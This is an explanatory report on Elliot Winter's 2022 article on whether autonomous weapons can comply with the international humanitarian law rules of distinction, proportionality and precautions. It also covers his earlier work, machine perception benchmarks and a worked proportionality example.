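# Elliot Winter on whether autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law

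## The article and the rules of war it applies

"The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principles of International Humanitarian Law" is a 2022 article by Elliot Winter, an international lawyer at Newcastle University in England. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* (volume 27, issue 1, pages 1–20). Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight, whichever of them started it. Winter asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with three of its rules: distinction, which confines attacks to military targets; proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians; and precautions in attack, which requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians.

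Winter argues that autonomous weapons cannot yet comply with international humanitarian law but may be able to later. The main reasons they cannot yet comply are that artificial intelligence is not advanced enough and that the weapons lack contextual awareness, a grasp of the situation around a possible target. Winter also holds that the route to lawful autonomous weapons is shorter than many people realise, and that future machines could follow the rules "more rigorously than human beings". This report takes its claims about the 2022 article from the abstract in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *IHL Bibliography* (2022), and the detailed reasoning from Winter's articles of 2018 and 2020.

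Winter's argument combines a reading of what the three rules require of an attacker with an assessment of what machines could do in 2022. Machines change faster than treaties, so a reader can accept Winter's reading of the law and still want to recheck the conclusion a few years later.

Winter chose existing rules as the test because states had not agreed on new ones. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular arms. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), the parties to that convention reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL covers the development and use of these weapons, and the UN General Assembly did the same in 2023 and 2024. IHL does not mention autonomous weapons, but its rules are technology neutral, meaning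 that they regulate an attack regardless of what the attacker uses.

The 2022 article does not address the morality of autonomous weapons or their compatibility with other branches of international law, such as human rights law. A finding that some future weapon complied with IHL would therefore not settle whether anyone ought to build it. In November 2022, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) treated the idea of a machine "deciding" to kill a person as a problem of human dignity. It separately held that conformity with IHL depends above all on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so Winter's choice of test is conventional, at least for those three rules.

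### Winter's earlier work

Before entering academia, Winter practised law and appeared in court for the UK and Scottish governments. He has since given legal training to the armed forces, and in 2023 he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. His 2022 article draws together several years of narrower work, covering both distinction and proportionality and adding precautions. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter (2018) examined proportionality and considered what utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, could contribute to a machine's decisions. In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) divided the task of telling civilians from combatants into observing, recognising and judging. A second 2020 article, *Pillars not Principles*, dealt with the structure of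 IHL.

Winter's 2022 article is about whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules of war. He dealt with criminal responsibility for breaking those rules in a 2021 paper in the *University of Pittsburgh Law Review*, where he asked whether courts could convict software developers of war crimes involving autonomous weapons. He examined joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which people who share a criminal purpose can be held responsible for crimes that others in the group commit. He concluded that the doctrine could and should apply to developers in certain contexts, which would help to avoid a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is held responsible for what the weapon did.

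### The three rules in Additional Protocol I

The main written source for all three rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies to wars between states. Under article 49, any use of violence against the enemy counts as an "attack", even a purely defensive one, so the rules on attacks also apply to a gun that only defends a base.

The rule of distinction starts with article 48, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to one of a few similar groups. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article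 51 prohibits targeting civilians. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

An attacker has to know what people are doing, and sometimes what they intend, as well as whether they belong to the enemy's army. Under article 51(3), civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer who lays a mine is a lawful target while laying it. Article 41 protects soldiers who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight because they have surrendered, been captured, or become unable to defend themselves through wounds or sickness. Under article 52, a building or vehicle becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can meet that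 test while a sniper is on its roof and no longer meet it once the sniper has left.

Proportionality applies once the attacker has found a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on what the commander could reasonably expect from the information available before the attack, so a higher death toll than anyone foresaw does not in itself break the rule. An attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode. The treaty does not define how much harm is excessive or how to weigh civilian lives against military gains, which have no common unit of measurement.

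Article 57 sets out the precautions, starting with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent after the decision to attack that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. "Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, so the standard varies with the time and equipment the attacker has.

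Each of the three rules applies to an attack on an army lorry full of ammunition parked beside a market. Under distinction, the lorry is a lawful target. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected deaths among the shoppers against the military value of destroying the ammunition. Precautions might mean waiting until the market closes or using a smaller warhead, and they require calling off the strike if a bus pulls in. An attack that satisfies distinction and proportionality can still be unlawful if the attacker ignored an easy way of sparing people.

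### States outside the treaty, and the review of new weapons

A treaty binds only the states that join it. More than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not. They remain subject to customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law obliges them to do it. A 2005 ICRC study found that all three rules are part of customary IHL, in civil wars as well as wars between states. So Winter's three tests apply even to states outside the treaty, though the customary rules may differ in detail from the written ones. For instance, the United States long denied that customary law required attackers to presume that a person was a civilian when in doubt, until the Department of Defense added a presumption of that kind to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023.

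Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out its own reviews, and no international body checks them. This duty is less clearly part of customary law than the three targeting rules are, although the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Software makes review harder because an update, or learning in the field, can change how a weapon behaves after an army's lawyers have approved it.

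The phrase "some or all circumstances" means that a reviewer, who looks at one weapon and its expected uses, can approve it for the open sea but rule it out for cities. Winter asks about autonomous weapons as a class, so the answer has to be more general, and exceptions to it are easier to find.

### Why humanity and military necessity drop out

Many accounts of IHL list more principles than Winter's three. British and American military manuals, for example, also include military necessity and humanity. According to the abstract of the 2022 article, Winter sets these two aside as "false principles" before the testing begins. He argues this more fully in *Pillars not Principles*, where he treats them as the opposed aims on which all of IHL rests. Military necessity justifies force that helps to defeat the enemy, and humanity justifies limits on the suffering that force causes.

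The rules are compromises between military necessity and humanity. Proportionality is the plainest example, because it allows some civilian deaths for the sake of necessity but forbids excessive ones for the sake of humanity. On this view, a commander cannot break the rule on distinction and plead necessity, because the states that wrote the rule had already taken necessity into account. It also makes little sense to test a weapon against either aim directly. An engineer can try to build a machine that holds fire on people who are surrendering, but "be humane" does not give the engineer or a judge a standard for testing the machine.

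Some lawyers will resist the consequences of holding that humanity and military necessity are not rules in their own right. Additional Protocol I refers to the "principles of humanity" in article 1(2), a version of the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of those principles, and of "the dictates of public conscience", in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners for a ban have relied on that clause to argue that killing by machine is unlawful however accurate the machine becomes. Military necessity can also serve as a restraint. In its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, the ICRC drew on both ideas to argue that attackers should use no more force than they need, even against a lawful target, which could sometimes mean capturing a person instead of killing them. If Winter is right, both arguments lose their legal basis, and the outcome depends only on distinction,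 proportionality and precautions, which are tests that a better machine might one day pass. Much of the optimism in his 2022 verdict therefore depends on denying that humanity and necessity are separate rules.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In his 2020 article on distinction, Winter defines an autonomous weapon broadly, as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, even if a person supervises it. Specialists often describe three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Winter's definition covers the second and third.

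Britain and France had both proposed stricter definitions. In military doctrine of 2017, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and work out for themselves how to achieve it. France told an informal meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in April 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons would have no human supervision and no link to the chain of command. Winter rejects both. Few commanders would want a weapon they could never contact again, so almost no weapons would fit the French definition. Winter's main complaint is that autonomous weapons lack judgement, but a machine that understood its commander's intent would already have much of it, so the British definition would assume an answer to the question under study. Under either definition, a government could also deploy a weapon that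 finds and kills people by itself and truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons.

American policy is closer to Winter's view. Heller (2023) quotes the Department of Defense directive of January 2023, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input, even if its operator can override it. The abstract of the 2022 article contains no definition, but Winter does not seem to have narrowed the term since 2020. In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a July commentary for the legal news site JURIST, he adopts the American wording and writes that the category "now includes fielded hardware". His example is Bullfrog, a system that the US Marine Corps selected that month, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. However, if a marine has to approve each shot, Bullfrog falls outside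 the definition, because aiming at a target is not the same as engaging it.

A wide definition makes the 2022 verdict that autonomous weapons cannot yet comply harder to defend as a general statement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and often under human supervision. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles far out at sea is an autonomous weapon on Winter's definition, but it can probably be used lawfully today because there is almost no need to distinguish civilians from military targets there. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more generally that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly and misunderstand what distinction requires. The 2022 verdict is much stronger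 for weapons that must pick out people, or objects that civilians also use, in places where civilians live. The ICRC also describes a recent trend towards loosening the limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons, so such uses may become more common.

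## Distinction: why Winter finds machine judgement lacking

In the abstract of his 2022 article, Winter blames a lack of contextual awareness, but his step-by-step analysis of distinction appeared two years earlier in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*. He split the task of telling civilians from combatants into three abilities: a weapon has to observe its surroundings, recognise the people and objects in them, and judge from the situation whether it may attack. He found that machines might already surpass people at observing and recognising, but that their judgement was still far more limited. He concluded that deploying autonomous weapons with the technology of 2020 would break the rule of distinction.

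Suppose a drone's camera picks up a shape on a hillside. The machine first observes the shape's position and outline, then recognises it as, say, a man in enemy uniform with a rifle. If he is holding the rifle above his head with both hands, the machine must also judge whether he is surrendering. Winter's case against the machines of 2020 rests almost entirely on this last step, judgement. If machines were also weak at observing or recognising, they could break the rule of distinction before they had to make any judgement.

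### Observation and recognition

Winter's evidence on observation comes mostly from civilian industry. He cites a drone from the American company Exyn that mapped a disused mine as it flew, an Airbus airliner that used cameras to take off automatically in a test announced in January 2020, and PatScan, a set of sensors from the Canadian firm Patriot One that detects concealed weapons. Sensors like these can detect things that a person would miss in the dark or under clothing. Good sensing in a mine or at an airport is weaker evidence about a battlefield, where enemy soldiers use camouflage, decoys and smoke. Still, few people would dispute that machines are better than humans at observation.

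Recognition would be simpler if every fighter wore a uniform. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, militia members must wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance to qualify as prisoners of war if captured. Article 44(3) of Additional Protocol I relaxes this for fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians because of the nature of the hostilities. They remain combatants if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying before an attack. Winter also discusses the "little green men", the Russian soldiers who took over Crimea in 2014 in uniforms without insignia. Software that looked for a flag on the sleeve would have needed other clues to identify them.

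Winter uses image classification to show how well machines recognise things. In 2017 Malong Technologies, a Chinese company that makes product-recognition software, won the WebVision contest with an accuracy of 94.78%, compared with 94% to 94.9% for people. He also cites a breast-screening study by Scott McKinney and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2020. Compared with the doctors who had originally read the scans, their system reduced missed cancers by 9.4 percentage points in an American sample and 2.7 in a British one, and false alarms by 5.7 and 1.2 points respectively.

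These results are good, but they don't quite show that machines recognise targets better than people. Malong's score matches the human one. WebVision also counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses, while a weapon gets only one guess. Doctors can later check a breast scan result with a biopsy, but no visible feature identifies combatants in every war.

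Accuracy of around 95% also has different consequences once the classifier controls a gun. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the streets of a town, 20 of them fighters, and a weapon classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will mark 19 of the fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians as targets, so 72% of its targets will be civilians. A human sentry who was equally accurate at first glance would make the same mistakes, but would normally have more information before firing.

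### Surrendering soldiers and civilians who pass on information

A machine can recognise a uniformed soldier perfectly and still kill him unlawfully, because he may be surrendering. Under article 41 of Additional Protocol I, soldiers are hors de combat once they clearly express an intention to surrender, provided that they do not then commit a hostile act or try to escape. Surrender changes the meaning of a soldier's behaviour but not his uniform or face, and the treaty does not list the gestures that count. Raised hands usually mean surrender, but a soldier might be waving to a comrade, and a wounded one might be unable to raise his hands. Some soldiers pretend to surrender so that they can attack, and killing an enemy that way is itself a war crime. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to small drones, but a human pilot was watching through the camera and working out what they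 wanted.

Civilians can lose their protection by participating directly in hostilities, without looking any different. Winter relies on the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to inflict death, injury or destruction on protected people or property. It must cause the harm directly, which under the guidance generally means in one causal step. It must also be designed to support one party at the expense of another, so an armed robbery for private gain does not count, even during a war.

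Passing on military information may or may not meet those conditions. Winter cites the 2008 *Strugar* appeal judgment from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik. The judges counted transmitting military information for a belligerent's "immediate use" as direct participation. They listed gathering and transmitting military information more generally as indirect participation, which leaves a civilian's protection intact.

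If a woman on a balcony is phoning an artillery crew with the position of a passing column of tanks, the tanks' side may attack her until she stops. Attacking her would probably be unlawful if she were describing the tanks to an intelligence officer for next month's report, and certainly unlawful if she were telling her mother that she is frightened. A camera would record the same picture in all three cases. Intercepting the call would help, but the machine would then have to understand what she said and work out how soon anyone meant to use it.

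### Machines with a single objective

Winter's evidence that machines could not make such judgements comes from some of AI's best-known successes. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven Atari video games. The network received the pixels on the screen and the score, and learned which moves raised the score. It beat an expert human player at three of the games, including Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock down a wall. It was much worse than people at games that required longer-term strategy. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion at the board game Go by five games to nil. Go is far more complicated than Breakout, but AlphaGo also had a single objective, to win.

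Winter's other example is RoboWeedMaPS, a Danish project that uses image recognition to tell weeds from crops so that farmers can spray only where they need to. Of the three, this is the closest to a weapon, since it picks out targets from among things it should spare. But it doesn't have to recognise surrender, and farmers can tolerate losing a few crops to its mistakes.

Winter thinks targeting requires an attacker to weigh competing aims in context. He presumably means military necessity and humanity, since he refers to *Pillars not Principles* at this point. No machine in 2020 could do that weighing, so he infers that fully autonomous weapons would be unlawful for the time being.

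This is hard to reconcile with his own theory of the law. If the states that wrote the rule on distinction had already balanced necessity against humanity, an attacker who applies the rule should have nothing left to balance. Article 41 forbids attacking the soldier if he is surrendering, so the attacker only has to establish whether he is. Winter's best reply is probably that an attacker who is unsure must still balance the two aims. Article 50 requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, but some doubt almost always remains, and waiting for more certainty can lead to deaths on the attacker's own side. When Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applied only to "substantial doubt" and did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A machine that followed the British reading would have to weigh one aim against the other, although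 an unmanned weapon with no friendly soldiers nearby could usually hold its fire without endangering its own side.

"Judgement" in Winter's argument covers both working out what is going on and deciding what to do when aims conflict. The examples of the surrendering soldier and the woman on the balcony mainly concern the first ability, while the Atari and Go examples mainly concern the second. Machines could acquire one before the other.

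A weapon without judgement breaks the rule of distinction only in attacks that call for judgement, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* objects that the rule governs uses of weapons rather than weapons themselves. The ICRC's 2026 position paper is closer to Winter, since it holds that the targeting rules presuppose an assessment of the specific context. It adds that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if machine learning keeps changing how it works after activation, because the user cannot then predict or control its effects. Winter's objection would apply even to a weapon that behaved exactly as its user expected, if it could not tell when a soldier was surrendering.

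### When Winter expected machines to catch up

Winter expected the obstacle to disappear eventually, and used forecasts of human-level AI to estimate when. He cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI arriving between 2040 and 2050. He considered 2062 a sound estimate, a date taken from the title of a 2018 book by the computer scientist Toby Walsh.

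Winter still held much the same view in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. He told the House of Lords committee that AI could perform specific tasks such as image recognition but lacked the advanced reasoning needed to distinguish combatants from non-combatants (Newcastle Law School, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

By late 2026 many researchers expected human-level AI decades before 2062. Human-level AI is also a higher standard than Winter's argument needs. A weapon would not need to match people at unrelated tasks such as law to tell a surrender from a wave, so machines might be able to apply distinction before they reach human level in general. They might also take longer, if the models that fit inside a weapon stay well behind the best ones.

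### What machines could perceive and judge in 2026

The claim that machines pursue one objective at a time fairly described the Atari player, but it is now out of date. General-purpose models take instructions in ordinary language, often with several conflicting aims. If someone asks for a program that is fast, secure and cheap to run, a model will trade these aims off against each other and explain the choice. If conflicting aims were the only obstacle to autonomous weapons complying with the rule of distinction, that obstacle would already look much smaller than it did in 2020. However, success at writing software does not show that a model would weigh aims well when somebody's life is at stake, and none of the benchmarks discussed here tests targeting.

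The evidence gives less support to Winter's view that machines had largely solved recognition. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests models on intuitive reasoning about images. It analyses 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks, and attributes 53% to visual perception and 41% to latent inference, which roughly means working out something that the picture implies but does not show. Abstract reasoning accounted for 5%, although a benchmark of intuitive tasks probably requires little of it. One failure in five came from misidentifying an object, a person or a role, the kind of error that could lead a weapon to mistake a medic for a rifleman.

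The models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that five or more of them got wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. An army therefore could not rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, and a thousand drones running the same software might all misread the same scene.

Models still have trouble with perception and with one part of judgement, latent inference. Latent inference is close to what Winter means by situational awareness, because the scene can at most imply the woman's purpose on the balcony. Reversing his ranking to say that machines can now judge but cannot see would therefore be too simple.

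Some of the errors are very basic. One image in *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, shows a person whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes are turned to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models each answered, three times out of three, that the person was looking towards the observer. The researchers chose the image as an illustration, and they caution that they have not isolated perception as the cause of the errors or measured how common this kind of failure is. They also point out that a model can give the right answer while marking the wrong part of the image as its evidence, which matters a good deal if the model is aiming a weapon.

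Machines do better than people at some spatial tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested how well people and models could judge positions and distances in a scene after a movement. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. The gap was wider on questions with a threshold, such as whether one object is near another, where the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People's errors came mainly from not updating the scene in their heads. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative, but it fits what Winter wrote about observation. Machines seem to be better at working out where things are than at working out who people are and what they are up to.

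The leading models usually run in data centres. A drone needs autonomy most when the enemy has jammed its radio link, and it can then only use a model that fits on its own computer. Results for GPT-6 Astra are therefore likely to be better than a small weapon could achieve.

### Evidence from the battlefield

There is little published evidence on how well weapons recognise targets in the field. In *How Autonomous Weapon Systems Threaten International Humanitarian Law*, a paper for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), Sara Bazoobandi (2026) writes that the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan are not reliable at telling fighters from civilians in cities. She gives no error rates, and her table of existing systems weakens the claim. It lists two weapons used in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, and classes both as having a human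 in the loop, which puts them outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon that she uses. Civilian deaths from such weapons would be evidence about the people who chose the targets, or about the weapons' accuracy, but only weak evidence about machine judgement.

The two weapons that Bazoobandi lists as having no human in the loop detect simpler targets than combatants. Israel's Harpy uses radar signals to find and attack enemy air defences, and the American Sensor-Fuzed Weapon releases submunitions that detect the heat of vehicles. Their designers could leave out most of what Winter calls judgement because the sensors respond to a physical signal. This approach works better for radars than for vehicles, because civilian vehicles such as buses also give off heat.

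Bazoobandi expects cities to be the hardest setting for autonomous weapons and demilitarised zones to be relatively straightforward, because targets should be easier to identify where there are no civilians. This reasoning leaves out surrender. Her table includes the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot in the zone between the two Koreas, and gives its level of autonomy as unclear. North Korean soldiers have defected across that border, and a machine that fired at every enemy uniform it recognised there could kill people trying to surrender.

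## Proportionality, precautions and the overall verdict

An attacker who has correctly identified an enemy target must still decide whether destroying it would justify the likely civilian deaths. Winter took up that question in his 2018 article in the *Groningen Journal of International Law*, and was more hopeful about it than about distinction, the subject of his article two years later. He gave a tentative "yes" to the question of whether machines with limited intelligence could apply proportionality. He thought people could make the value judgements beforehand and leave only the arithmetic to the machine.

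Winter assumed that machines would not understand proportionality for decades. Until then, people would have to settle the hard questions in advance, and a weapon could only apply the resulting rules to the facts it found. Such rules are hard to write for proportionality, which has always relied on people to give it content. Winter cites the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The UN tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Michael Newton and Larry May, whose book on proportionality Winter uses throughout, argue that generations of commanders have given the rule a fixed core. Even if they are right, a programmer can't do much with a shared understanding that soldiers have never written down.

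### From driverless cars to Bentham

Winter looked for a model in driverless cars, whose makers also have to decide in advance who gets hurt. A Mercedes-Benz manager said in 2016 that the company's cars would save the person inside. This approach doesn't help with weapons, because they have no passengers and a rule that always favoured one side would leave nothing to weigh. A German government commission allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries, but barred manufacturers from giving weight to age or sex. It also concluded that no general rule could settle a choice between one life and another. As Winter reads its rules, the car should hand such choices back to the driver, but a weapon with a jammed radio link cannot hand them to an operator. Of the commission's rules, he kept only the permission to count casualties.

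Counting casualties led Winter to the "hedonic calculus" of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the late eighteenth century. Under this method, you add up the pleasure and the pain an action would bring to everyone it affects, and the action is right if the pleasure is greater. Winter substitutes military gain for pleasure and harm for pain. He mentions objections to utilitarianism from Immanuel Kant and A. J. Ayer but doesn't try to answer them, because he thinks proportionality is a utilitarian rule, whatever the merits of the philosophy.

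Proportionality matches Bentham's utilitarianism only loosely. Bentham counted everyone's pain, while proportionality ignores the deaths of enemy soldiers. It also applies only to attacks on military targets. The rule of distinction forbids aiming at civilians whatever the military gain, and a utilitarian would struggle to accept such an absolute ban. Winter also tends to describe proportionality as requiring that harm not exceed gain, whereas article 51 forbids harm that is "excessive" in relation to the advantage. Harm could slightly exceed gain without being excessive. A programmer can still use Bentham's method of calculation, but the treaty doesn't require it.

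### What goes into the sum

Before a machine can weigh military gain against civilian harm, someone has to decide what counts as each. Lawyers disagree about whether political advantage counts as a gain. Winter cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which in 2005 upheld an Ethiopian air strike on an Eritrean power station, partly because the strike put pressure on Eritrea to agree to a ceasefire. Additional Protocol I lists death, injury and damage to property as harms, but it is unclear whether injury includes trauma from seeing the aftermath of an attack, or illness from breathing the smoke. Winter would include everything by default, since any omission could distort the result.

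The answer also depends on how much of a military operation the attacker treats as one attack. If a strike destroys a tank, the military advantage might be the lives saved or the strike's contribution to capturing a whole base. Britain, Canada and at least ten other states have adopted the broader view. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, also refers to "overall" military advantage, although the ICRC insisted during the drafting that the word did not change the IHL standard.

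Winter accepts the broader view of gain on condition that attackers take an equally broad view of harm, including the long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. He calls states' reluctance to do this "perverse". The condition matters a great deal for software. If programmers count a share of the whole campaign's success as gain from each strike, but count only that day's deaths as harm, they build in a bias towards judging attacks proportionate.

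### A common unit

Winter's solution to the lack of a common unit comes from Newton and May, who suggest expressing a target's value, where feasible, as the number of lives that destroying it would save. Both sides of the comparison can then be measured in lives.

It still doesn't specify how many serious injuries equal one death. Winter turns to Bentham's seven dimensions of pleasure and pain to make this comparison: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance of producing more of the same), purity (the chance of not producing the opposite), and the number of people affected. Some of these are easy to apply. Certainty becomes a probability, and bombing a waterworks has high fecundity because thirst and disease follow. But the list only identifies what to measure, and Winter acknowledges that people would still have to choose the numbers.

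Winter notes that the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million in 2016, to show that governments already put numbers on lives. Officials use such figures to decide whether, say, a safer road junction is worth its cost. The figures are based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which is a poor guide to how many strangers an army may kill. The example shows that a state could write down a number, which is all Winter needs to claim that the task is possible, but it gives no reason to think the number would be right.

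Lives saved is also an incomplete measure of military advantage. An invading army that destroys a bridge's defences so it can cross may cause more deaths on both sides. Under IHL, this is still a military advantage, even for an aggressor, but a weapon that counted only lives saved would score it at zero or below.

### A hypothetical case: five civilians and two targets

Suppose an autonomous drone finds two military targets, each next to a house, and attacking either is expected to kill five civilians. One target is a lorry carrying spare uniforms. The other is a rocket launcher whose crew is preparing to fire at a camp where soldiers from the drone's own side are sleeping. Most commanders would probably call the first attack disproportionate, and many would accept the second.

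To reach the same answers by calculation, the drone would first have to estimate how many people were in each house and how likely the blast was to kill them. An expected toll of five could mean five almost certain deaths or a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty, and the treaty has no rule on whether to treat these alike.

The drone would then have to estimate what would happen if it held its fire. Say the launcher has a 50% chance of firing before anyone else can stop it, and its rockets would kill 40 soldiers. Destroying the launcher would save 20 lives on average. Destroying the uniforms might have a 10% chance of saving one soldier, or 0.1 lives on average. Making these estimates is much harder than counting people in a house, because they depend on the enemy's plans and on what the rest of the drone's own army is doing.

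Finally, it would have to compare the two sides. Let *w* be the number of soldiers' lives that a state treats as equal to one civilian life. On Winter's method, the attack is disproportionate if 5 × *w* is greater than the number of soldiers' lives saved:

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Expected soldiers' lives saved | Disproportionate if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry with uniforms | 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
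| Rocket launcher | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The lorry is an easy case, since the attack would be disproportionate unless the state valued a civilian at no more than a fiftieth of a soldier. The launcher is harder, because two states that agreed on every fact could still reach different verdicts. A state that valued all lives equally would allow the attack, while one that valued each civilian as much as five soldiers would forbid it.

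Better sensors and more data could improve all the estimates in this example, but they could not supply *w*. Additional Protocol I gives no figure for it, because the states that drafted the treaty agreed on the word "excessive" and left the weighing to those who plan attacks. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. Calculation can therefore settle cases where any defensible value of *w* gives the same answer, but close cases depend on the choice of *w*, which is a value judgement.

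### Setting the values before the war

Winter sees the need to choose values in advance as an opportunity. Commanders now weigh lives in the middle of a battle, often with incomplete information and in fear for their own. Lawyers, ethicists, officers and policymakers could instead settle the values calmly before a weapon was deployed, and the weapon would apply them without an instinct for self-preservation. States could publish their values, as they sometimes do with rules of engagement, and could agree to put more weight on civilian harm than the law requires. Winter thinks such agreements might be more achievable than a ban on autonomous weapons, because only 22 states supported a ban in 2018 and none of them was a global military power.

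A study he cites suggests that they would be difficult too. In *Science* in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people approved of driverless cars that minimised total deaths but would rather buy one that protected its passengers. States might likewise approve of a high *w* for everyone while giving their own weapons a low one. Software is easy to change and hard for an enemy to inspect, so cheating would be difficult to detect.

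Values chosen in peacetime could also not fit the situation. A bridge may have high military value while enemy reinforcements are approaching it and almost none once they have crossed. Planners could set a different value for each case, but the weapon would then have to detect which one applied. According to an argument on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, nobody has to program a response to every possible situation, because legality depends on what people knew when they deployed the weapon. That makes the task easier for a short attack on a known target than for a weapon that spends hours searching for one.

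Winter's premise that machines can only apply values that people have set for them is less plausible now than when he wrote. A current language model, given the facts about the lorry and the launcher, could weigh them without being given *w*. But it would be using values learned in training, which no government had chosen or published. Winter's scheme needs people to choose the values openly, so a weapon that could make its own judgements might suit it less well than one that could only apply the values it was given.

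### Precautions, duty by duty

Winter added precautions to his analysis in a 2022 paper. He doesn't specify in the abstract which of the duties in article 57 a machine could meet, but his earlier findings have different consequences for each duty, and the wording of article 57 also matters.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that article 57 does not require human judgement in targeting decisions. Jensen reads the article as requiring an analysis before force is used, which an autonomous system could complete without meaningful human control, the standard under which people must keep enough control over a weapon's use of force. This conclusion applies only if the weapon can take all the required precautions, and a rigorous weapons review must establish whether it can. If Jensen is right, the test for each duty is whether it is carried out, either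 by the machine or by people before launch.

People can verify a fixed target, such as an ammunition depot, before they launch the weapon. If the weapon is to find its own targets, much of the verification has to happen in flight. As Winter pointed out in 2020, the machine may recognise a soldier but fail to detect that he is surrendering. The duty to verify targets requires an army to do what is feasible, so an army that could easily have sent a person to look, or used a weapon with a working video link, may have trouble defending a machine's mistake.

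Planners can usually choose the means and method of an attack before launch, including the warhead, the angle of approach and the time of day. A machine might also do this well, because the choice often doesn't require weighing civilian lives against military gain. If two warheads are equally likely to destroy the launcher, but one would kill two civilians and the other five, the first is better at any value of *w*. The same applies to choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage, once someone has decided that the advantages are similar. The choice is still hard when the safer warhead is also less likely to destroy the launcher.

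People can warn a town by radio, leaflet or telephone, and can decide whether the need for surprise rules out a warning. A machine could also send the warning. But if a weapon chooses its targets later, the planners may not know which street to warn. They could warn everyone in the search area, but the treaty requires warnings to be effective, and a vague warning covering a whole district for several days may not tell anyone when to leave or where to go.

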